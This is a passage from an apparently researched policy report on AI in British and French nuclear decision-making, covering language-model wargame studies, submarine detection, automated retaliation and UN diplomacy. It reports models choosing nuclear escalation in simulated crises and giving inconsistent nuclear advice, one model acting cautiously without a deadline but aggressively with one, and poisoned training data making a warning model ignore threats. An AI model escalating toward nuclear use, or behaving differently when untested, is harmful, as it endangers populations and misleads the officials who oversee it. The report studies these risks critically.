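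### Language models in nuclear crisis games

Other researchers have tested what the software itself might recommend. In an early experiment, apparently the simulation that Saltini cited, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented countries in wargames. The models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases arms races ended in nuclear use. Those models are now several generations old, so the study matters mainly for the questions it raised.

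In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London ran a more elaborate experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers, in 21 games with 329 turns altogether. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

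Payne also built in accidents. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that model. The opponent saw the action and had to infer whether it was deliberate.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

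The most important result for decision support is the effect of a deadline. Payne scored each action on a scale where 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full nuclear war. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest score was typically 175, and it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, its highest score was typically 900, and it won three-quarters of its games. A ministry that had tested this model only without a deadline would have considered it cautious.

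The games had features that encouraged escalation. Models could win or lose, and some scenarios described an opportunity that might not come again. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. There were also only 21 games, so a few unusual ones could shift the percentages considerably.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, came closer to testing AI advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. In these crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers put each question to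 each model five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, but nuclear threats were more common. Nuclear use and threats together made up 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. This combined share also varied by country, even when the rest of the scenario was identical. Averaged over all the models, it was 13.8 per cent for Britain, 16.8 per cent for France, 9.6 per cent for the United States and 31.1 per cent for North Korea.

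The difference between Britain and France may reflect their published policies rather than a bias, since models often reasoned from a country's policy and France's includes a nuclear warning shot. Even so, a model the British had tested for their own use might give the French different advice.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would see one confident answer and no sign that the next might be different. Asking five times would expose the disagreement, though five identical answers could still be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

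Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. They have no human experts' answers to compare with those of the models. All the questions were in English, but an earlier study by Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. French officials would presumably want a test in French.

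Models used nuclear weapons in almost every game in Payne's study but recommended them in fewer than one answer in fifty in Jensen's. The studies used mostly different models, but the set-up probably matters more. Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and could lose, while Jensen's answered a single question. Neither result is a general measure of how dangerous AI advice would be.

Experiments in which models play leaders are even weaker evidence about leaders who take advice from models. For bad advice to lead to a nuclear strike, a model would have to give it, officials would have to pass it on, and a leader would have to accept it. Payne's games concern only the first step. The aircraft experiments concern the last, but in a task where mistakes had no consequences. The two sets of results cannot simply be multiplied, because a cadet who accepts a wrong answer about a wing shape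 might still refuse to threaten nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together, which would test all three steps at once.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Someone who knew this might discount a model's advice, as people do with a hawkish colleague's. But they would need to know which way the model leans, and GPT-5.2 leaned in opposite directions with and without a deadline.

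### What people get wrong without AI

Defenders of decision support can fairly object that the argument above compares software with a perfect human. In the bomber crisis, analysts without software might have read only 300 of the 6,000 reports. They could easily have missed the runway notice too, and would have had less time to check the satellite image. If software reads the reports in a minute, staff can spend the next half hour on the most important evidence, provided their superiors do not act sooner instead.

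People also reject good advice. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Horowitz and Kahn found that AI advice helped some participants. Among those who were bad at recognising aircraft, the people who knew most about AI used its advice well in nearly 70 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for those who knew least.

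The Soviet false alarm of September 1983, which Stanislav Petrov declined to report as an attack, supports both sides of the argument. The warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five missiles. A modern neural network trained on thousands of recordings of sunlit cloud might have avoided that error, but its developers would have needed recordings of that unusual light, which the Soviet engineers evidently had not foreseen. An independent radar would have been a safer remedy, since there were no missiles for it to detect.

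Petrov's own reasoning worked like a second sensor. Suppose he thought, given the tension at the time, that the alarm had an even chance of being real, and that one real American attack in a hundred would begin with only five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. The evidence then favours a false alarm by fifty to one, and the chance of a real attack falls to about 2 per cent. These numbers are also invented, to illustrate how much one piece of knowledge from outside the sensors can change the estimated chance of an attack.

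Programmers could write this knowledge into the software as a rule that a warning of only a few missiles is probably false. The rule would be dangerous against a country that might fire only one or two, as France would in a nuclear warning shot. An officer who trusted Petrov's reasoning could also dismiss that shot as a false alarm, but one who knew French doctrine could set the rule aside. Software would apply the rule unless someone had thought of the exception.

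The case also shows the risk of relying on a person. Petrov had to break protocol to act as he did, and Messmer records that Petrov's superiors officially reprimanded him for it. A more obedient officer might have passed the alarm on, leaving Soviet leaders to judge it with less time and less knowledge of the system's faults. If British or French procedures punish officers for doubting the software, the human check could fail just as easily.

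## Whether hidden submarines remove the need for fast, automated decisions

Petrov had only minutes to judge the alarm because real American missiles would have landed within about half an hour and could have destroyed Soviet missiles in their silos. A British or French leader might have just as little warning, but would lose much less by waiting, because the submarine on patrol could still retaliate hours or days later. On this argument, neither country gains anything from launch on warning or from a machine that retaliates by itself, and software that assesses a warning would need to be accurate but not fast.

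A submarine protects the missiles but not the person who orders their use. A Prime Minister who waits to find out whether an alarm is real may be killed if it is. The Soviet Union built its Dead Hand system to deal with this problem. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once switched on, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them and the link to the leadership was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision. Britain's letters of last resort serve a similar purpose without automatic sensors, and a submarine's captain can take time to establish that the government has gone.

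All of this depends on the submarine staying hidden.

### How navies find submarines

Sound travels well underwater, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening. Passive sonar picks up a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener, but a single sensor usually gives only a direction. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports Chinese estimates of detection ranges in a strait near Japan. An array of microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49. A much larger array on the seabed would detect the slow one at 5 to 63 kilometres. Missile submarines can move slowly because they don't need to reach a particular place. Stefanick cites the 2009 collision between the British submarine *Vanguard* and the French *Triomphant* in the Atlantic as an example of how hard modern submarines are to detect,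 even for each other.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo. It works against a silent target, but the target can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can pick up the echo, so it has time to avoid detection.

A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and sensors can detect this from about a kilometre away. The effect weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range takes a sensor eight times as sensitive. Some researchers claim that quantum magnetometers could reach six kilometres, which would take a sensor about 216 times as sensitive. Stefanick warns that decoys could easily fool such a sensor. *Quantifying the advantage of vector over scalar magnetic sensor networks* (2025) finds that a sparse network on the seabed can outperform a denser one if its sensors measure the direction of the field as well as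 its strength. That could make it cheaper to watch a strait or the approaches to a port, but watching an ocean would still take an enormous number of sensors.

Satellites can detect indirect signs of a submarine, such as its wake. The wake disturbs the water and changes its temperature, and the disturbance can spread to the surface, where radar may detect it through cloud and at night. Detection is much less likely when the submarine is slow and deep or the wind is strong. A laser in orbit can reach below the surface, but cloud blocks it.

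A navy could try to follow a submarine with underwater drones. According to a Chinese calculation that Stefanick cites, a large drone with an improved power system could travel 2,780 kilometres at 5 knots (9.3 kilometres an hour). It would run out of energy after about twelve days, long before the end of a normal patrol, and another drone would have to take over wherever the submarine was. Stefanick assumes that drones could communicate over 10 kilometres, which he considers generous, and calculates that covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 of them.

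*Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that ocean warming affects how sound travels underwater and will shorten the range at which submarines can be detected in most of the areas it examined.

### Why one detection soon loses its value

Suppose an aircraft detects a submarine and then loses it. A submarine moving at 5 knots, or five nautical miles an hour, can be anywhere within 120 nautical miles a day later. The area to search is a circle:

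area = π × (speed × time)² = π × (5 × 24)² ≈ 45,000 square nautical miles

This is about 155,000 square kilometres, larger than England. Because the time is squared, the area grows faster the longer the hunters wait.

| Time since the contact | How far the submarine could have gone | Area to search, in square nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 nautical miles | about 80 |
| 6 hours | 30 nautical miles | about 2,800 |
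| 24 hours | 120 nautical miles | about 45,000 |
| 3 days | 360 nautical miles | about 407,000 |

In one of Stefanick's examples, an attack submarine searches a strip 20 kilometres wide at 10 kilometres an hour. The submarine would need about a month to cover the 24-hour circle once, and its target could have left long before then.

The circle is the worst case for the hunters. Coastlines, shallow water and knowledge of past patrols would rule out some of it. But if the crew knew someone had found them, they could speed up, which would make the submarine noisier.

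The first row of the table is more worrying for Britain and France. Hunters who return within an hour have only 80 square nautical miles to search, which a few aircraft could do. To threaten a missile submarine, an enemy therefore needs a steady series of contacts, at most a few hours apart, until it attacks. It could instead follow the submarine from its base, as American submarines followed Soviet ones during the Cold War. Stefanick considers this the most plausible approach, and Atlantic Bastion could help Britain prevent it.

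The defenders have an advantage near their own coast because they can install more sensors there. If those sensors detect a lurking hunter at three times the rate that the hunter detects missile submarines, they will find the hunter first three times out of four. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a pursuer past the sensors.

### What AI adds to the search

AI could help produce a steady series of contacts by combining signals that are too weak to act on separately. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues in the institute's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have good sensors but struggle to sort the data, which is messier and more plentiful than people can manage.

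In an example with invented numbers, a navy divides the sea into squares, and the chance that a given square contains a submarine is one in 10,000. A seabed microphone picks up a faint hum there, a magnetic sensor a slight distortion and a satellite a possible wake. Each of these signals is ten times as likely if a submarine is present. An analyst who saw only one would put the chance at about one in a thousand and ignore it. Software that saw all three could multiply them:

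odds of a submarine = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 0.1

The chance is now about one in eleven, which would justify sending an aircraft. As with missile warning, the multiplication is valid only if the signals have separate causes, and a passing cargo ship might produce all three.

Stefanick doubts that better software can overcome noise. A search of a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour, and each can produce a false alarm. Software that links contacts into a track can also link false alarms into a track that looks just like a real one. Above a certain density of false alarms, tracking fails even with unlimited computing power. Neural networks have improved sonar in particular tasks, but they still do worse when the signal is weak relative to the background noise.

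His paper went through official security review in February 2024, and AI has improved greatly since. The point about unlimited computing power still holds because it concerns data quality. But better AI could improve the data by helping navies design quieter drones or more sensitive instruments.

AI also helps the side that is hiding. Defenders know their own waters and can record them continuously, so they have better training data than a visiting force. They can use generative models to produce convincing false signals, although Stefanick notes that playing back a recording of a submarine already works quite well as a decoy.

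### Whether the oceans will become transparent

Forecasters who expect submarines to lose their ability to hide generally look at how many technologies are improving at once. In *Transparent Oceans?*, a study from the Australian National University, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) considered the basic science of detection over the following thirty years and whether countermeasures could keep up. They judged that countering new detection methods might be "insuperable". *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), the ANU School of Cybernetics' account of the study, says that the submarines' present advantages are "likely to evaporate".

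David Stupples thinks the oceans may become transparent sooner, by the 2030s. In City St George's *AI, drone ships, new sensors could leave submarines few places to hide* (2025), he expects AI to direct a connected network of sensors and predict where submarines will go, much as meteorologists moved from observing the weather to forecasting it. His forecast assumes that somebody will build and maintain the network, and that it will keep working when an enemy jams it or cuts its cables.

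In a Chinese study from August 2025, Meng Hao, an engineer at a helicopter research institute, and his colleagues described an AI system that would leave a submarine only a 5 per cent chance of escape, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI could cut submarines' survival chance*. Asia Times reports a response from Kaushal and his RUSI colleague Edward Black that the system would need several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. Few places in the Atlantic are likely to have both. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raises the possibility that the claim is psychological warfare.

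Sanchez (2026) makes the most thorough recent case against the idea that the oceans will become transparent, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*). He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection. He calls that improvement evolutionary, and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion for the next twenty years and beyond, assuming that the hiding side will use the same technology to protect its submarines and that an ocean-wide surveillance network would be visible early enough to counter.

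A witness told a British parliamentary committee that NASA once layered several kinds of sensor over a small area, about 25 miles off the coast, and could see everything down to the seabed. The witness added that nobody can do this across an entire ocean.

The sceptics' case is stronger for now because they consider the whole task of finding, identifying and following a submarine, while the forecasts of transparency rest mainly on better sensors and software. But the two sides are partly considering different periods. Britain and France are both building new missile submarines that should still be in service after 2050, when the Australian forecast would have come true. Stefanick's reassurance also does not fully apply to Britain and France, which have only four missile submarines each, because he studied American, Russian and Chinese submarines.

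### What each country would lose

Having few submarines matters because an enemy has to find all those at sea. In Stefanick's example, ten attack submarines hunt five missile submarines, and each missile submarine moves about in a known area of 600,000 square kilometres. The hunters detect anything within 10 kilometres and never raise a false alarm. If it takes a time *T* to search an area once, the chance of finding a moving target there after a time *t* is:

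chance of detection = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here *T* is about 63 days. After 60 days, the hunters have roughly a 60 per cent chance of finding any particular submarine, but only about a 10 per cent chance of finding all five.

Suppose the same ten hunters look for a single British submarine in 3 million square kilometres of the Atlantic. *T* is again 63 days, so the chance of finding it within 60 days is about 60 per cent, and there is no second submarine to find. This estimate is far too favourable to the hunters. If they could detect a quiet British boat only within 2 kilometres, the chance would fall to about 17 per cent. After finding it, they would have to follow it until the attack. For comparison, the entire US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022. Even so, Britain and France depend more on the quietness of each boat than a country with a large fleet does.

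If an enemy sank Britain's only submarine on patrol, Britain would have no nuclear weapon ready to use until another could sail. The F-35A aircraft it is buying would not fill the gap, because the American president would have to authorise the use of their bombs. If France lost its submarine on patrol, it would still have its air-launched missiles.

Those aircraft would bring back some of the time pressure that submarines remove. An enemy knows where the air bases are and could attack them by surprise, so the Rafales might have to take off as soon as sensors detected incoming missiles. The President could still recall them before giving the final order, so this would differ from launch on warning. But the more France relied on the aircraft, the more it would need fast and accurate warning, and the stronger the case for using AI in a scheme such as JEWEL. Spreading the aircraft across partners'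 bases, as envisaged under forward deterrence, would ease the problem.

Detection also affects the debate about giving Britain a second nuclear system of its own, which Wyn Bowen advocates. Armed Forces Press (2025) carries an American version of the argument, that if submarines became easier to find, the United States could compensate with mobile land-based missiles and missile defences. Britain has no second force to strengthen. It could guard against bad luck by keeping two submarines at sea instead of one. If an enemy had a 10 per cent chance of finding each, and the two searches were independent, its chance of finding both would be 1 per cent. But a new kind of sensor that could find one submarine could probably find the other, and only a different kind of weapon would protect Britain against that. If Sanchez is right, this danger is too remote to justify building such a weapon now,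 but if Bradbury and colleagues are right, Britain might have to start long before the danger was obvious, because new weapons take decades to develop.

A Prime Minister might also mistakenly believe that an enemy had found the submarine. For example, sonar software might wrongly report that a Russian submarine was following the British one on patrol. The Prime Minister would then face pressure to use the submarine's missiles before losing them, and would seem to have hours to decide instead of days. The sensible responses are to evade the pursuer or send out a second submarine. Britain could prepare for both in advance, and neither requires a decision about using nuclear weapons. An exaggerated foreign claim about AI's ability to find submarines could create the same pressure if leaders believed it.

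### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

Even a country with plenty of time to respond might want to automate, because an enemy may doubt that the country's leader would retaliate against a nuclear-armed state and invite destruction in return. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine would be doing much the same. This differs from Lowther and McGiffin's argument for automation, which is based on a shortage of time.

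Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea by asking British people to imagine being the target of such a threat. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Everyone first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version Russian leaders kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would fire automatically, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that it was switched on.

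The researchers ran the experiment three times, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Members of the public saw one version of the explicit threat, while MPs saw both in random order. For the second and third runs, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision.

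In the first experiment, people put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when a machine would launch it than when Putin kept the decision. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent when the decision was Putin's. In the second experiment, people again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was not statistically significant.

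The MPs reacted differently. They thought a strike was almost as likely without automation (38.5 per cent) as with it (39.1 per cent), yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Nine points is only about ten of the 117 MPs, so the result needs to be replicated.

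Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of people thought a nuclear strike likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat, automated or not. A government could therefore make its threats considerably more believable by stating them clearly, without automating anything.

The scenario also avoided a serious practical difficulty by stating that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove to an enemy that its system was on, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could make the threat less effective.

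### Why a more believable threat may be a worse policy

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation. They write that "this does not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems", because doing so could make nuclear use more likely. Their experiments measured how people react to a threat, but a government must also consider what happens if the threat fails or the machine makes a mistake.

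A calculation with invented numbers shows how a threat can deter better and still be more dangerous. Suppose that over ten years there is a 2 per cent chance that an enemy will cross a country's red line, and a 50 per cent chance that the country's leader would respond with nuclear weapons. The chance of nuclear use is then 1 per cent. Automation halves the chance of the enemy crossing the line, but the machine always fires if the enemy does, and it also has a 0.5 per cent chance of firing on a false alarm. The chance of nuclear use rises to about 1.5 per cent.

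- With a leader in control, the chance of nuclear use is 2% × 50% = 1%.
- With automation, it is 1% × 100% + 0.5% = 1.5%.

Automation has prevented half the attacks but made nuclear use 50% more likely. Without false alarms, nuclear use would be equally likely with or without automation. The leader's freedom to hold back makes the threat less believable, but it also prevents a nuclear strike when deterrence fails.

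The public in the first experiment saw some of this danger. They put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon by mistake more than 13 points higher when the system was automated, while MPs saw no significant difference. The public's fear might be useful to a country trying to frighten its opponent, but that country would also run the risk of accidental use. Explicit threats of both kinds also made the public more hostile to Russia and keener on higher defence spending, so a successful threat might leave the country that made it facing a stronger opponent a few years later.

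Britain and France have less to gain from automation than Russia did in the experiment. An enemy is likely to believe that either would retaliate if its own cities were destroyed, and a submarine at sea gives it the means. It is less certain that either would risk those cities for an ally. Schwartz and Horowitz recall that Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris". Poland or Germany could now ask the same about France and its forward deterrence. An automatic guarantee might reassure them, but France would have to specify in advance exactly which attacks would trigger it. The President could then no longer decide, for example, that a Russian advance a few kilometres into Poland was not worth a nuclear war.

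## Whether the promise can be checked or made binding

Britain and France have reasons to leave nuclear decisions to a person, but everyone else has to trust that they do. In 2025 a group of states without nuclear weapons asked the UN General Assembly to demand that every nuclear-armed country keep these decisions under human control. Britain and France voted against the resolution.

### Resolution 80/23

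Mexico proposed the resolution and submitted the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). All six countries belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) calls the resolution the General Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command systems.

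The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly:

- demanded that people keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated;
- urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems will never start a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and to explain how they put this into practice as far as national security allows;
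- called for common understandings and confidence-building measures;
- put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

The Assembly's resolution is not legally binding, so even its "demand" is a political appeal. It does not ask anyone to remove AI from a command system, and it sets up no inspections.

The General Assembly resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported it.

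Britain and France voted against a text whose preamble takes note of their 2022 promise, quoting its words about "informing and executing" decisions. However, the Assembly urged other states to make declarations like the one by China and the United States, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Why Britain and France voted against it

Britain, France and the United States gave their reasons on 31 October 2025, after the vote in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. Their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) covers several nuclear resolutions and has only three sentences on this one. The three governments said they could not support the resolution because it did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and they repeated their commitment to human control.

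The complaint has some basis, because the only benefits the Assembly mentioned were for disarmament, such as better verification. It did not mention software that might help a leader recognise a false alarm.

But other governments made much the same complaint and voted differently. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records Egypt, Switzerland and Japan explaining their votes. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani summarised the explanations given by Russia, China and Pakistan in a January 2026 piece for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

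| Country | Vote | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | For | The risks are real and cover a nuclear weapon's whole life; Mexico had weakened the text to win over nuclear states, which rejected it anyway |
| Switzerland | For | The concerns are legitimate, but the text could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war |
| Japan | Abstained | Risks and opportunities need to be balanced |
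| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond command systems, and differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Britain, France and the United States | Against | The text did not sufficiently reflect AI's benefits |

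Switzerland also thought that the Assembly had ignored what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons and had left the follow-up work vague, but it still voted in favour. A state with doubts about how the text treated AI's benefits could therefore vote for it, vote against it or abstain, so those doubts cannot fully explain why Britain and France opposed it.

Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding text can create. The wording partly supports this. The 2022 commitment covers "critical" actions, while the Assembly demanded control and oversight of whole command systems. If British software filtered out radar noise without supervision, ministers could say that the 2022 commitment didn't cover that step because it wasn't critical, but they might have to defend it under the Assembly's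 text. Britain and France may also have wanted to vote with the United States, although they have not given that as a reason.

British and French resistance to UN texts on military AI seems to be specific to nuclear weapons. On the same day, the Assembly passed a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5 and another on autonomous weapons by 164 to 6. Britain and France neither opposed nor abstained on either. The United States voted against both. It objected that the general resolution could lead to "a global governance regime", Klare reports.

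### Diplomacy in 2026

The NPT conference in spring 2026 was a chance to reach an agreement on AI that the nuclear-weapon states would accept, because its members decide by consensus. By late May, ICAN France complained that the latest draft had weakened its references to human control and the risks of AI. The conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

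The subject was due back at the First Committee that autumn under resolution 80/23. Luna (2026) reported in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* on 3 November that Mexico was promoting an international initiative to stop AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction. The aim, as Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, described it, is close to what Britain and France already promise. But another Assembly resolution would have no more legal force than resolution 80/23.

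Progress on military AI in general has also been slow. The Assembly asked for a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in 2026, after which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, would send the First Committee a factual summary. Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep talking. Whether any future rules would be binding was left unresolved because of opposition from countries including the United States and Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A binding agreement on nuclear command would be even harder to reach, because the systems are more secret.

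Russia wants the nuclear-weapon states to discuss the subject among themselves. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. Its *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued in November that security agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards. The same day, the association published a news report that the nuclear-weapon states were consulting while President Trump talked of denuclearisation.

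A private discussion among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would suit Britain and France, since all five have similar secrets to protect. Britain and France could describe their procedures more frankly there than in the General Assembly, but other countries would learn only what the five agreed to publish.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended their first review conference by calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. They warned about AI in early-warning, command, control and communications systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The treaty binds only its members, none of which has nuclear weapons, so the appeal puts political pressure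 on Britain and France but does not bind them.

A future resolution could address the British and French complaint about AI's benefits. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, accepted at a forum on 29 November that AI could process data quickly and identify threats more accurately. He also warned that its speed could leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis. If Mexico put both points in a new resolution and Britain and France still voted against it, they would need a different explanation for their vote.

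### Why checking is hard

Arms control works best for things that inspectors can count, such as missile silos, which take a long time to build and are visible from space. But a trained AI model is a computer file that an engineer can copy to another machine in minutes, delete before an inspection and restore afterwards, or retrain so that it behaves differently the following week.

Suppose Britain promised to keep machine learning out of its nuclear command system and let inspectors examine 200 of its 2,000 computers, chosen at random. If one computer contained a forbidden model, the inspectors would have a 10 per cent chance of choosing it. To raise the chance to 90 per cent, they would have to examine 1,800. Even this assumes that Britain had listed every computer and that the inspectors would recognise the model when they saw it. Lin doubts that they would recognise it, because a state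 could disguise its code.

A partial solution is to take a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could record the hash of an approved program and check it again a year later without reading the program. A match would show that the approved file was still on the disk, but not that the computer was running it or that the program was safe.

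A government may not know everything about its own model. An enemy who tampered with the training data could make a warning model ignore a particular threat, and Mennesson and Harjani note that the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis. Foreign inspectors with a few days and limited access would be even less likely to find it.

Foreign inspectors could learn things that would help an enemy. If they discovered that a warning model had never been trained on a certain kind of decoy, their government could build that decoy. If they examined software that reroutes orders around damaged transmitters, they would learn which transmitters mattered most. Britain and France have particular reason to worry about this, because each may have only one submarine on patrol and must be able to reach it.

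The part of the 2022 commitment about executing decisions would be easier to demonstrate than the part about informing them. If British missiles cannot leave a submarine until an officer pulls a trigger by hand, the navy could show a trusted ally the trigger and its wiring. It could not do the same for the information the Prime Minister receives, because software could have changed that information at any point between the satellite and the briefing paper without leaving any sign in the paper.

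### Published policies and agreed definitions

Even without inspections, governments could publish more detailed rules. Neither Britain nor France has explained publicly how it applies its promises to particular tasks. A more useful policy might require an officer to examine the sensor data before any warning produced by machine learning can reach the Prime Minister. An enemy would learn little from that rule, and members of parliament could ask whether the armed forces were following it.

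The policy would show what limits the government had set, but not whether officers kept to them during a crisis. A joint declaration would have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) proposes one at a high political level, alongside voluntary national measures. Leaders who signed it would suffer more political damage if somebody exposed a breach, but the declaration would not make a breach easier to detect.

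Either country could make its policy binding at home by putting it into law. The French defence code already sets out how the government controls the nuclear forces, so France could add a rule about software to it. Britain would need a new Act of Parliament. The next leader would find a law harder to drop than a ministerial statement. But a court could hardly enforce the law during a nuclear crisis, and judges would need access to secret evidence to rule on it afterwards.

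Governments would also have to agree on what their promises mean. Britain and France promise "control and involvement", while the Assembly demanded "control and oversight". Oversight might require only a person who watches the system and can stop it. RSIS lists the definitions of control and oversight among the open questions.

Negotiators could work through invented cases, such as warning software that hides low-scoring detections. One government might say that the engineer who set the threshold controls the software. Another might insist that the officer on duty must be able to see the hidden detections. Comparing their answers would expose such disagreements. No government would have to reveal its real system, so the exercise would not show how any of those systems work.

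What an agreement prohibits also depends on how it defines AI. Mennesson and Harjani define it as systems trained on large datasets, which excludes systems that follow pre-programmed rules. If an agreement used their definition to ban AI from launching weapons, it could still allow a simple automatic launcher, such as a version of the Soviet Dead Hand with no official in the bunker. The 2022 commitment avoids this loophole because it doesn't mention AI. The Assembly avoided it by including command systems that don't use AI.

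### Exchanges on testing

Britain and France could compare how they test software for nuclear use. They already share the Epure laboratory while keeping their warhead designs and results separate, and their officials can meet through the Nuclear Steering Group. Each could tell the other, without handing over a model, whether its tests included broken sensors, deliberate deception and sleep-deprived operators.

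Such an exchange could expose careless testing. It could not prove that a model was safe, because even a long series of successful tests leaves some doubt. Suppose a missile-warning model passes 3,000 independent tests without raising a false alarm. A model that raised one in every thousand checks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing as well:

chance of no false alarms = (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

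Suppose tests showed that a model's false alarm rate was probably below one in a thousand checks. If the system made one check a minute, a rate just below that would still produce more than one false alarm a day. To show with the same confidence that false alarms occur less than once a year, the developers would need about 1.6 million tests without a false alarm. The tests would also have to resemble real conditions, which nobody can guarantee for a nuclear attack.

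An exchange would also miss anything that changed afterwards. If France retrained a model the following month, Britain would be relying on results from software that France no longer used. The two countries could reduce this problem by agreeing to report major updates.

### Fail-safe reviews

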